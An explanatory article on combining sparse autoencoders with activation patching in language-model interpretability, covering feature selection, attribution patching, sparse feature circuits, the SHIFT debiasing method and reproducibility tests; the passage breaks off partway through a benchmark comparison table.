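# Sparse autoencoders in activation patching: choosing features, measuring their causal effect and reproducing the result

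## Sparse autoencoders, activation patching and how they are combined

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features. In activation patching, researchers replace one internal value while the larger network runs, let everything after it recompute, and measure how much the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Since 2023, researchers have combined them, using SAEs to find candidate features and patching to test whether those features affect the output.

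The test matters because an SAE is trained only to rewrite the larger network's internal states compactly, without regard to that network's output. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning to a human reader, such as being active on legal terms, and still have no effect on the output. For the same reason, a feature's effect on the output is a separate check on it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) makes this point.

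### Activation vectors and the trouble with neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The vector that runs from layer to layer is called the residual stream. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this literature. Attention blocks move information between tokens, MLP blocks transform each token's vector separately, and both add their outputs back into the stream. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of either kind of block.

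Individual neurons, the single entries of an activation vector, are often poor units to study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues examined, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Switching off such a neuron may well change the output, but it is hard to tell which of its roles caused the change.

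The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several kinds of input is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but if each feature is rare, two of them seldom interfere. Bricken and colleagues add a second reason, which holds even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires on one kind only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires on two kinds.

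### What an SAE computes

An SAE splits an activation vector **x** as follows:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its coefficient on this token, which is zero or positive. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant bias. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, is the reconstruction error, which is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and it usually contains far more directions than the vector has entries. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries 64 times as large as the vector, giving 32,768 features for a vector of 512 entries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million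 features trained on GPT-4. The autoencoders are called "sparse" because nearly all the coefficients are zero on any one token.

To get the coefficients, the SAE's encoder first computes one raw number per feature, $z = W_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}$. It then uses a rule to determine which numbers to keep, and sets the rest to zero. The table shows the results of three common rules for four made-up raw numbers: 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5.

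| Rule | What survives | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive number | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | the k largest numbers | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with threshold 0.5 | every number above the feature's threshold | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |

ReLU alone leaves too many features active, so training a ReLU SAE adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients (the L1 penalty). This penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, including those that should be large. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage on a small synthetic model by keeping the same features active and re-fitting only their coefficients. The coefficients of the L1-trained SAE rose by 22.5% on average, while those of a TopK SAE hardly changed. The shrinkage matters for patching because the size of the edit depends directly on the size of the coefficient.

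TopK needs no such penalty because it fixes the number of active features. A simple token therefore gets as many features as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number vary between samples by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ samples. After training, the method switches to one fixed threshold, so a BatchTopK SAE then applies the JumpReLU rule.

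A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. It leaves a feature's coefficient unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny shift in one usually changes no coefficients and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoided this problem by estimating the gradient of the expected loss. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features.

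None of the rules removes the reconstruction error. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, it accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. This error can considerably affect the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Anyone who patches features therefore has to decide what to do with the error term, and the choice affects the result.

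### Activation patching

Patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. Marks and colleagues use the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", which a competent model should continue with "is" and "are" respectively. Because the prompts differ only in grammatical number, any difference between the model's two runs is related to number.

The experimenter also needs an output score. A language model gives every possible next token a raw number, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities afterwards. A common score is the logit difference:

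$$m = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is})$$

This equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because the normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels. The procedure, with "The teachers" as the prompt to edit, goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The teacher" and save the value of the part under test.
2. Run the model on "The teachers", and overwrite that part with the saved value when the computation reaches it.
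3. Let all later layers recompute, and read off the score.
4. Subtract the score of the ordinary run on "The teachers".

The result is the indirect effect of the part. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, with $x_{clean}$ for the prompt to edit and $x_{patch}$ for the prompt that supplies the new value:

$$IE(m; a; x_{clean}, x_{patch}) = m\big(x_{clean} \mid do(a = a_{patch})\big) - m(x_{clean})$$

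The $do(\cdot)$ comes from the theory of causal inference. It means that the experimenter sets $a$ by hand and leaves everything upstream alone.

A logit difference is used instead of the probability of "are" because a transformer's parts add their contributions together, and logits follow those sums almost linearly while probabilities do not (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally, such as a part that merely predicts a verb. However, damaging the model in any way tends to flatten its predictions, which moves the logit difference towards zero, so a patch can appear to have a specific effect when it has only broken something. Heimersheim and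 Nanda advise checking the individual logits too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different scores and different ways of corrupting a prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

The direction of patching also affects the result. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, a part is spoiled in a run where the behaviour is intact, which tests whether the part is necessary. In denoising, a part is repaired in a run where the behaviour is broken, which tests whether the part is sufficient. They warn that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs both part A and part B, noising A alone breaks it, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still wrong. If either part is enough by itself, denoising one restores the behaviour and noising one does no harm.

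### What to put in place of the old value

The new value does not have to come from a second prompt. Three choices are usual.

A counterfactual value is the value the part takes on the other prompt, as in the steps above. Patching it in changes only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how much freedom this gives the researcher. Values from "The Louvre is in" locate the parts that handle the landmark, while values from the Italian version of the sentence locate the parts that handle the language. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. They also note, as earlier researchers had argued, that an advantage of counterfactual values is that the model does produce them on some input.

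Zero ablation sets the value to zero. It needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the part contributes, relevant or not. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value for a neuron but much less so for an SAE coefficient, because the coefficient is already zero on most tokens and a zero means that the feature is absent.

Mean ablation sets the value to its average over a dataset, so its effect depends on the dataset. A plural-noun feature is rare in ordinary text, so its average there is close to zero and mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. In a dataset where half the prompts have plural subjects, the average is halfway between the singular and plural values. Mean ablation then removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural but keeps the feature's average contribution.

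Terminology is loose. Some researchers call only the counterfactual version activation patching, while Mueller and colleagues use the term for all of these interventions.

### Patching a single feature

An SAE feature is not a physical part of the model in the way a neuron is, so patching it takes one extra step. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave an early recipe. They encode the activation on both prompts, take the difference in the chosen coefficients, and add only that difference, multiplied by the feature directions, to the original vector:

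$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in F} \big(f_i^{patch} - f_i^{clean}\big)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

$F$ is the set of features under test. All other features and the reconstruction error stay unchanged. The model then continues from $\mathbf{x}'$.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the model's score on "The teachers" is 3.0 in favour of "are". A feature for plural nouns has a coefficient of 3 there and 0 on "The teacher". Patching changes the coefficient from 3 to 0 and the score falls to 1.2, so the indirect effect is 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8. The score still favours "are", so something other than this feature must also carry the plural. Zero ablation would give the same result here because the counterfactual value is zero. If the coefficient on "The teacher" had been 1, the counterfactual patch would have made a smaller edit than the ablation.

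### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one forward pass (a complete run of the model) for every feature. Features with a coefficient of zero on both prompts can be skipped, since patching them changes nothing. Every active feature must still be patched at every token, in every layer with an SAE, and again for each new pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give a sense of the scale for neurons in *AtP*, where a single 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

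Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. Treat the score as if it were a straight-line function of each internal value, and read the slope from the gradient:

$$\widehat{IE} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a = a_{clean}} \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

For one feature, this is the slope of the score with respect to the feature's coefficient, times the change in the coefficient. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give the changes for all features. One backward pass, the same operation that training uses, gives all the slopes. By the SAE formula, if the error term stays constant, the slope for feature $i$ is $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$, so the gradient at a single activation vector gives the slope for every feature in that vector's dictionary. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes roughly as much as four. Nanda estimated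 that, for the attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, this method reduces compute by a factor of about 30,000.

In the toy example, suppose the slope at a coefficient of 3 is 0.5. The estimate is 0.5 × (0 − 3) = −1.5, against a true effect of −1.8. The estimate is too small in magnitude because the slope is not constant and averages 0.6 between 3 and 0. The size of such errors in real models has to be measured. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, to be followed by real patching of the top candidates. Kramár and colleagues include this step in their method, patching candidates in order from the largest estimate down. Real patching will expose false alarms, but a feature wrongly ranked near the bottom is a worse problem because nobody will test it.

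### The steps of a typical experiment

Studies differ in detail, but most follow the same order.

1. Choose a dictionary: train an SAE on some layer of the model, or download a published one.
2. Write the prompts, either in pairs that differ in one respect or singly if the plan is to ablate.
3. Fix the score, for instance a logit difference between a right and a wrong answer.
4. Select features. Many researchers rank them by attribution patching and keep those above a threshold. Others pick features by what activates them, or by how closely their directions match a known one.
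5. Intervene on the selected features and recompute the score.
6. Evaluate the selection as a whole, preferably on prompts that played no part in choosing it.

For the last step Marks and colleagues use a measure called faithfulness. They treat the selected features as a circuit $C$, a subset of the model's parts that is supposed to produce the behaviour, and mean-ablate everything outside it. (They also score the connections between features, and call the resulting graph a sparse feature circuit.) With $M$ for the full model and $\emptyset$ for the model with everything ablated:

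$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's score.

### Rerunning, new prompts and new dictionaries

A researcher who reports that a result "reproduces" may mean any of three quite different things.

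The most modest form of reproduction is that the same code, run again on the same data, gives the same numbers. Even this fails more often than one might expect. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated checker that reran a circuit study written by an AI research agent and got a correlation of 0.72 in all three evaluation runs, where the original reported 0.66. In another project, the scripts for part of the evaluation were missing. Bal ran one pipeline on Linux and on Windows with fixed seeds and the same version of the PyTorch library. The two builds round differently in the last digit. For a deliberately poor SAE, this changed the number of features that counted as recovered from 18 to 19, because one feature sat almost exactly on the cut-off. Bal concludes that this kind of work cannot produce identical files across platforms, and that researchers should state how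 close a match they promise and on which machines.

A more demanding test keeps the model and the SAE and changes the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the prompts they were measured on. A feature that determines whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "The teachers" may do nothing in a longer sentence. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this kind of variation for units other than SAE features. For each example of a task, they identified the most important units and calculated the share that also appeared in at least half of the other examples' lists. Under one of their two scoring methods, the median share was 88.6% for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for single neurons. Fine-grained units can therefore be very important on one prompt and missing from the next prompt's list, and the same may be true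 of SAE features, which are also fine-grained.

The third test is to train a new SAE with the same data, size and settings but a different seed, the random starting point of training. Feature 412 in one dictionary is then unrelated to feature 412 in the other, so the features have to be matched. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing. One can then patch a feature's match in the new dictionary and check whether it has the same effect. In a test of fifteen dictionaries on a model of astronomical images, *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) found that the variation between seeds exceeded the effect being tested, and concluded that a causal test of a dictionary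 with a single seed is uninformative.

A replication can also reproduce an effect without finding the features that were supposed to explain it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) revisits an experiment on how a language model plans ahead when it writes verse, using different models and a different set of transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. It reproduces the shape of the original figure but does not find the features for the planned word that the original study located at the line break.

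### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how useful it is to patch SAE features. Marks and colleagues hold that sparse features are better units of causal analysis than neurons or attention heads, because people can interpret them and a small number of them accounts for much of a behaviour. Others doubt that SAEs add much to simpler units. Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than neurons for locating the variables a model computes with, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends getting as far as possible with neurons first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a middle position, that features can be worth using if they have an effect and also recur across training runs, since selecting only for a large effect often picks features that depend on the random seed.

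## The case for sparse features as units of causal analysis

Researchers who favour sparse features point to problems with the alternatives. An attention head or MLP block does many jobs at once, so finding that one matters for a behaviour doesn't show what it contributes. Single neurons are smaller units, but people can rarely interpret them. A linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect one concept in the activations, is easier to interpret, but someone has to choose the concept beforehand. Marks and colleagues argue that these tools are poorly suited to behaviour nobody anticipated.

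An SAE learns its dictionary before anyone picks a task, and many of its features have a recognisable meaning. If a few dozen features also carry most of the causal effect behind some behaviour, a researcher could find them by patching, interpret them, and learn how the model produces the behaviour without guessing the mechanism in advance. This only works if the number of features is small, which experiments can check.

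### Patching features in order of importance

Cunningham and colleagues ran an early check on indirect object identification, a task in which the model predicts who receives something. For example, the correct continuation of "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" is "Bob". A target version of the sentence replaces "Bob" with "Vanessa". The aim is to make the model's predictions on the original sentence match those for the target by editing its activations with the feature patch from the previous section. The main experiment applies the patch at every token in layer 11 of Pythia-410M.

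The remaining gap is the KL divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities, $p_z$ from the patched run and $p_y$ from the run on the target sentence:

$$D_{KL}(z\,\|\,y) = \sum_t p_z(t)\,\log\frac{p_z(t)}{p_y(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. Cunningham and colleagues used an existing algorithm, ACDC, to order the features by their effect on this divergence, averaged over 50 examples. They then patched the first k features for increasing k and plotted the divergence against k.

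They repeated the procedure with two other sets of directions. One came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The other was a dictionary they trained without the sparsity penalty. The sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches and smaller edits than the principal components to reach a given divergence. The non-sparse dictionary had no such advantage, so the gain seems to come from sparsity and not just from having a learned dictionary.

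The sparse dictionaries do worse at the far end of the plot. Some divergence remains however many features the experimenter patches, and more remains for the sparser dictionaries, which reconstruct activations less well. This follows from the patch formula, which leaves the original sentence's reconstruction error in place. After a patch to every feature, the vector still differs from the target's by

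$$\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}_{target} = \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}_{base}) - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}_{target})$$

A full set of principal components leaves no such remainder. A sparse dictionary therefore gets further with few edits but cannot finish the job.

This is one task in one small model, and the comparison is with principal components, not with neurons. We also can't learn what the features mean by counting patches. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked at individual features, including one whose effect on the output fits the text that activates it. It is active mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the logit of "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's".

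### Building a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues extended the approach from one layer to a whole network. For Pythia-70M, they trained SAEs on the embeddings and on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer. For Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, Google's published set of SAEs.

The method first rewrites each activation vector as its SAE's weighted sum plus the reconstruction error. The model's output stays the same, but every coefficient and every error is now a variable with its own gradient. If the code computes the error as the activation minus the reconstruction, any change in a coefficient cancels against an opposite change in the error, and every feature's gradient is zero. To avoid this, the code treats the errors as constants when it computes the features' gradients.

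Each feature or error at one token position is a node. Marks and colleagues next estimate every node's indirect effect using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the node's values on the original and counterfactual prompts. They use this method because plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers. When there is no counterfactual prompt, they estimate the effect of setting the node to zero.

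The method combines these estimates differently depending on the prompts. If all prompts follow a template, with the subject always in the same place, it averages each node's effect over the examples, and the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. Positions have no fixed role in ordinary text, so the method sums a feature's effects over all positions before averaging over examples, and each feature appears once. Suppose a feature has an effect of 0.3 at the subject and −0.25 at the end of the sentence. Both nodes pass a threshold of 0.1 in absolute value in templated data, but in ordinary text the effects sum to 0.05 and the feature is excluded. A feature with an effect of 0.5 on one example in ten and no effect on the rest is also excluded, because its average is 0.05.

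The node threshold $T_N$ does the selecting: the circuit keeps every node whose average effect is larger than $T_N$ in absolute value. A similar estimate applies to edges, the connections between nodes. For an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$ in neighbouring parts of the network, Marks and colleagues use

$$\widehat{IE}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{patch} - u_{clean})$$

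If patching lowers $u$ by 3, $d$ rises by 0.4 per unit of $u$, and the score rises by 0.5 per unit of $d$, the edge has an effect of 0.5 × 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6. Two neighbouring residual stream layers are also connected through the attention and MLP blocks between them, so for those edges the method subtracts the effect that passes through the blocks. The method also removes edges below a second threshold, $T_E$. The Pythia circuits for subject-verb agreement use $T_N = 0.1$ and $T_E = 0.01$ for sentences in which a clause or phrase separates the subject from its verb, and twice those values for sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject.

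### Results on subject-verb agreement

The main test uses four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with a noun:

| Structure | Prompt | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

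Marks and colleagues evaluate the circuit on sentence pairs they did not use to find it. The circuit's faithfulness, measured with every node outside it set to its mean value for that token position, should be close to 1. They also compute the faithfulness of the complement $M \setminus C$, which is everything except the circuit. They call this completeness, and it should be close to 0. If the complement scores 0.6, the model has other ways of getting the verb right that the circuit does not include.

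Fewer than 100 feature nodes account for most of Pythia-70M's performance, averaged over the four structures. When Marks and colleagues built circuits from neurons with the same procedure, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2-2B are about 500 feature nodes and about 50,000 neurons. In the complement test, ablating only a few feature nodes eliminates the models' performance on the task, while doing so with neurons requires ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

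Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of these scores because features in the first layers respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different words from the sentences that produced the circuit. The small counts therefore apply to what the model does with a noun's number after the first layers have processed the words.

The thresholds for agreement across a relative clause were chosen to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand, and they gave a faithfulness just above 0.2. The Pythia circuit, at a threshold of 0.1, has 86 nodes, and the Gemma circuit has 223. Both have a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuits people have actually read account for only about a fifth of the model's score on this task. The Pythia result is far below the average for Pythia circuits of about that size, so faithfulness must vary widely between the four structures.

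The features in those circuits are at least easy to understand. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of it, where the model uses it to predict the verb. Gemma also has features that track the number of the current noun phrase until the phrase ends. In Pythia, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features, which suggests that the model handles the two structures similarly.

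Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. In Pythia, random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Features with large estimated effects averaged 62.3 for the agreement task and 81.5 for a task about biographies. Neurons with large effects averaged 30.2 and 36.0, about the same as random ones. The raters were machine learning researchers from an online community interested in AI safety, so a wider public might disagree more. They also tended to label features by topic and overlook grammar, which is a drawback when the task is grammatical.

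### Behaviour that nobody specified

Linguists chose to study subject-verb agreement. To look for behaviours that nobody had chosen, Marks and colleagues collected passages of ordinary text on which Pythia-70M predicts the next token correctly and confidently. They grouped the passages by the model's internals, such as its activations or gradients, and computed a feature circuit for each group. This gave thousands of circuits with almost no human input.

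In one group, the model continues a numbered sequence, such as "Step 4" after steps 1 to 3. Some features in the circuit increment many kinds of numbers and letters, while others detect a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A" and copy the 3. Another group consists of passages where the next word is "to". One feature responds to words that can take an infinitive directly, as in "asked to", and another responds to objects that can come before one, as in "direct the user to". Each group looks like a single behaviour, but the features separate it into two. These examples illustrate what the method could offer, though Marks and colleagues describe evaluating such circuits as an open problem.

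### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

The most practical evidence for the position comes from SHIFT, a method for correcting a classifier that relies on an unintended cue. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

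SHIFT computes a feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the training data. A person then inspects each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the profession. The method sets the irrelevant features to zero, and can then retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant in Pythia, and 43 of 46 in Gemma. The table gives the percent accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

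| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Ablating random features | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Ablating the neurons that contribute most to predicting gender | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Ablating the features that contribute most to predicting gender | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Classifying by similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 |
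| Training on balanced data | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT performs nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it uses no labels that separate gender from profession. In Pythia, most of the gain comes from the ablation. In Gemma, the ablation also makes the classifier worse at recognising professions, and retraining corrects this without bringing the bias back. The keyword method does better on Gemma than SHIFT without retraining, but someone has to list relevant concepts such as "hospital" and "tenure" beforehand.

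The neuron results support the claim that features are better units than neurons. Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used the balanced data to pick neurons automatically, the result was much worse than with features, because the neurons that carry information about gender also help to identify the profession.

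SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is. This experiment doesn't really test that, since the people who judged the features had also designed the dataset and knew that the signal was gender. A stricter test would give the circuit to someone who didn't know what the signal was.

### What the error nodes contribute

The small circuits include error nodes as well as feature nodes. A feature node is a single number that a person can try to interpret, while an error node in Pythia-70M's residual stream is an unlabeled vector of 512 numbers. A circuit with 100 nodes, some of them errors, is therefore less compact than it sounds. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes cannot be compared fairly with neurons.

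They therefore also scored the circuits without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate damage. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and capped its performance, however many features the circuit contained. This makes sense because an attention or MLP error affects only what one block adds, while everything passed between layers goes through the residual stream.

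The complement test depends less on the errors, since ablating a few features eliminates the behaviour even when every error stays in place. On this evidence, the features are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient without the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to capture. Better SAEs may narrow this gap, as Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from qualitatively better SAEs.

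### Repeats in 2025 and 2026

Several later experiments have repeated parts of this work on models with up to 9 billion parameters. *RelP* (2025) rebuilds the agreement circuits with a different gradient-based estimate of each node's effect. Again, ablating a few feature nodes sharply reduces performance, while in Pythia a similar drop requires ablating hundreds of neurons. The result therefore doesn't depend on integrated gradients.

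*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds circuits by sparse regression, which fits a linear model of how features influence each other and pushes most connections to zero. It runs the faithfulness and completeness tests on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability, and leaves reconstruction errors out of its comparison with SHIFT. A small set of features still accounts for a substantial part of the behaviour. The evidence on connections is weaker because the paper ablates them in the fitted linear model rather than in the language model.

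*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the agreement test on the larger models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and SAE circuits are again small. However, the usual baseline takes its neurons from the output of each MLP block, after the block has mixed its internal neurons together. Using the internal neurons instead makes the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. With the estimate from *RelP*, about 200 internal neurons give near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on Llama. The contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons therefore partly reflects which neurons Marks and colleagues counted.

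Li and Subramani also used these internal neurons as their baseline, and built feature circuits for six tasks on Gemma-2-2B. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. On four tasks, ablating either kind of circuit reduced the model's accuracy far more than ablating a random set of the same size. But the selection rule probably explains much of the difference in size. For each example, they kept the top 10% of units, which meant 10% of about 240,000 neurons but only 10% of the 11,000 to 31,000 features whose coefficients differ between the two prompts. They also held the reconstruction errors fixed, and at layer 22 these errors made up 53% of the variance, much more than in Pythia-70M.

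One of Li and Subramani's tasks was indirect object identification, which Cunningham and colleagues had also used. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. Each prompt can therefore have a small circuit even if no single small circuit covers the whole task.

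In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) report the result that contrasts most sharply with the early ones. They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B as it wrote short programs and a rhyming couplet, and needed between 20,000 and 30,000 nodes to recover 60% of the model's prediction for a single next token. Part of the difference is due to the set-up, since their prompts are longer, they used only SAEs on MLP outputs, and they set everything outside the circuit to zero instead of to its average.

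Explaining the output on a single prompt is also a much broader task than explaining the difference between two. When two prompts differ only in "teacher" and "teachers", the circuit only has to account for the choice between "is" and "are", because everything the prompts share cancels out. A circuit for a single prompt has to include whatever helps to produce the token, from syntax to formatting. Unanticipated behaviour usually comes without a matching pair of prompts, so its circuits may be far too large to read.

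## The case that sparse features add little over simpler units

Sceptics note that the rest of the model receives only the edited activation vector, whichever dictionary a researcher uses to make the edit. A different dictionary can often produce the same vector, or one close enough to have the same effect. If changing an SAE feature flips the answer from "are" to "is", the edit has changed something the model uses, but the effect alone can't show that the model itself works with that feature.

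SAE features therefore have to be tested against alternatives. Sceptics compare them with raw neurons, with directions trained to represent a chosen concept, and with SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. If patching works just as well with these, a successful feature patch is weak evidence that the SAE found the model's own units.

### Testing for a variable the researcher has named

One track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, makes this comparison for neurons and trained directions. Each test starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. For two-digit addition, this is the method taught in school: add the ones digits, carry a one if they come to 10 or more, then add the tens. The carry is a variable in this algorithm, and the task is to find the part of an activation vector that plays the same role in the model.

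The test is an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the model. For example, the base prompt could be "17+25=", where the carry is 1, and the counterfactual could be "30+47=", where the carry is 0.

1. In the algorithm, compute 17 + 25 with the carry forced to 0. The result is 32 instead of 42.
2. Run the model on "17+25=", but give the chosen units the values they take on "30+47=".
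3. Check whether the model now answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two outputs agree. With $b$ for the base prompt, $c$ for the counterfactual, $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm with its variable $X$, and $\mathcal{N}$ for the model with the chosen units $\Pi$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b)=\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

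The score is stricter than an indirect effect, because a patch that only damages the model will change the output but rarely produce 32.

Another task uses ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions with four choices. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right choice is third in the base prompt, with choices labelled A to D, and first in the counterfactual, with choices labelled P to S. Swapping the position variable should make the model answer A, while swapping the answer variable should make it answer P. A good set of units has to carry one of these variables without the other.

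Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of dividing up the residual stream:

- **Trained directions.** Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the activation vector into new coordinates. It trains the rotation so that swapping a fixed number of these coordinates gives the output the algorithm predicts.
- **Neurons.** A learned mask, which is an on/off switch for each unit, decides which entries of the vector to swap.
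- **Principal components**, with the same kind of mask.
- **SAE features**, again with a mask. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and its counterpart for Llama, Llama Scope.
- **The whole vector**, with no selection.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The models are Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

| Units | ARC answer, Gemma | ARC position, Gemma | ARC answer, Llama | ARC position, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
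|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions (DAS) | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
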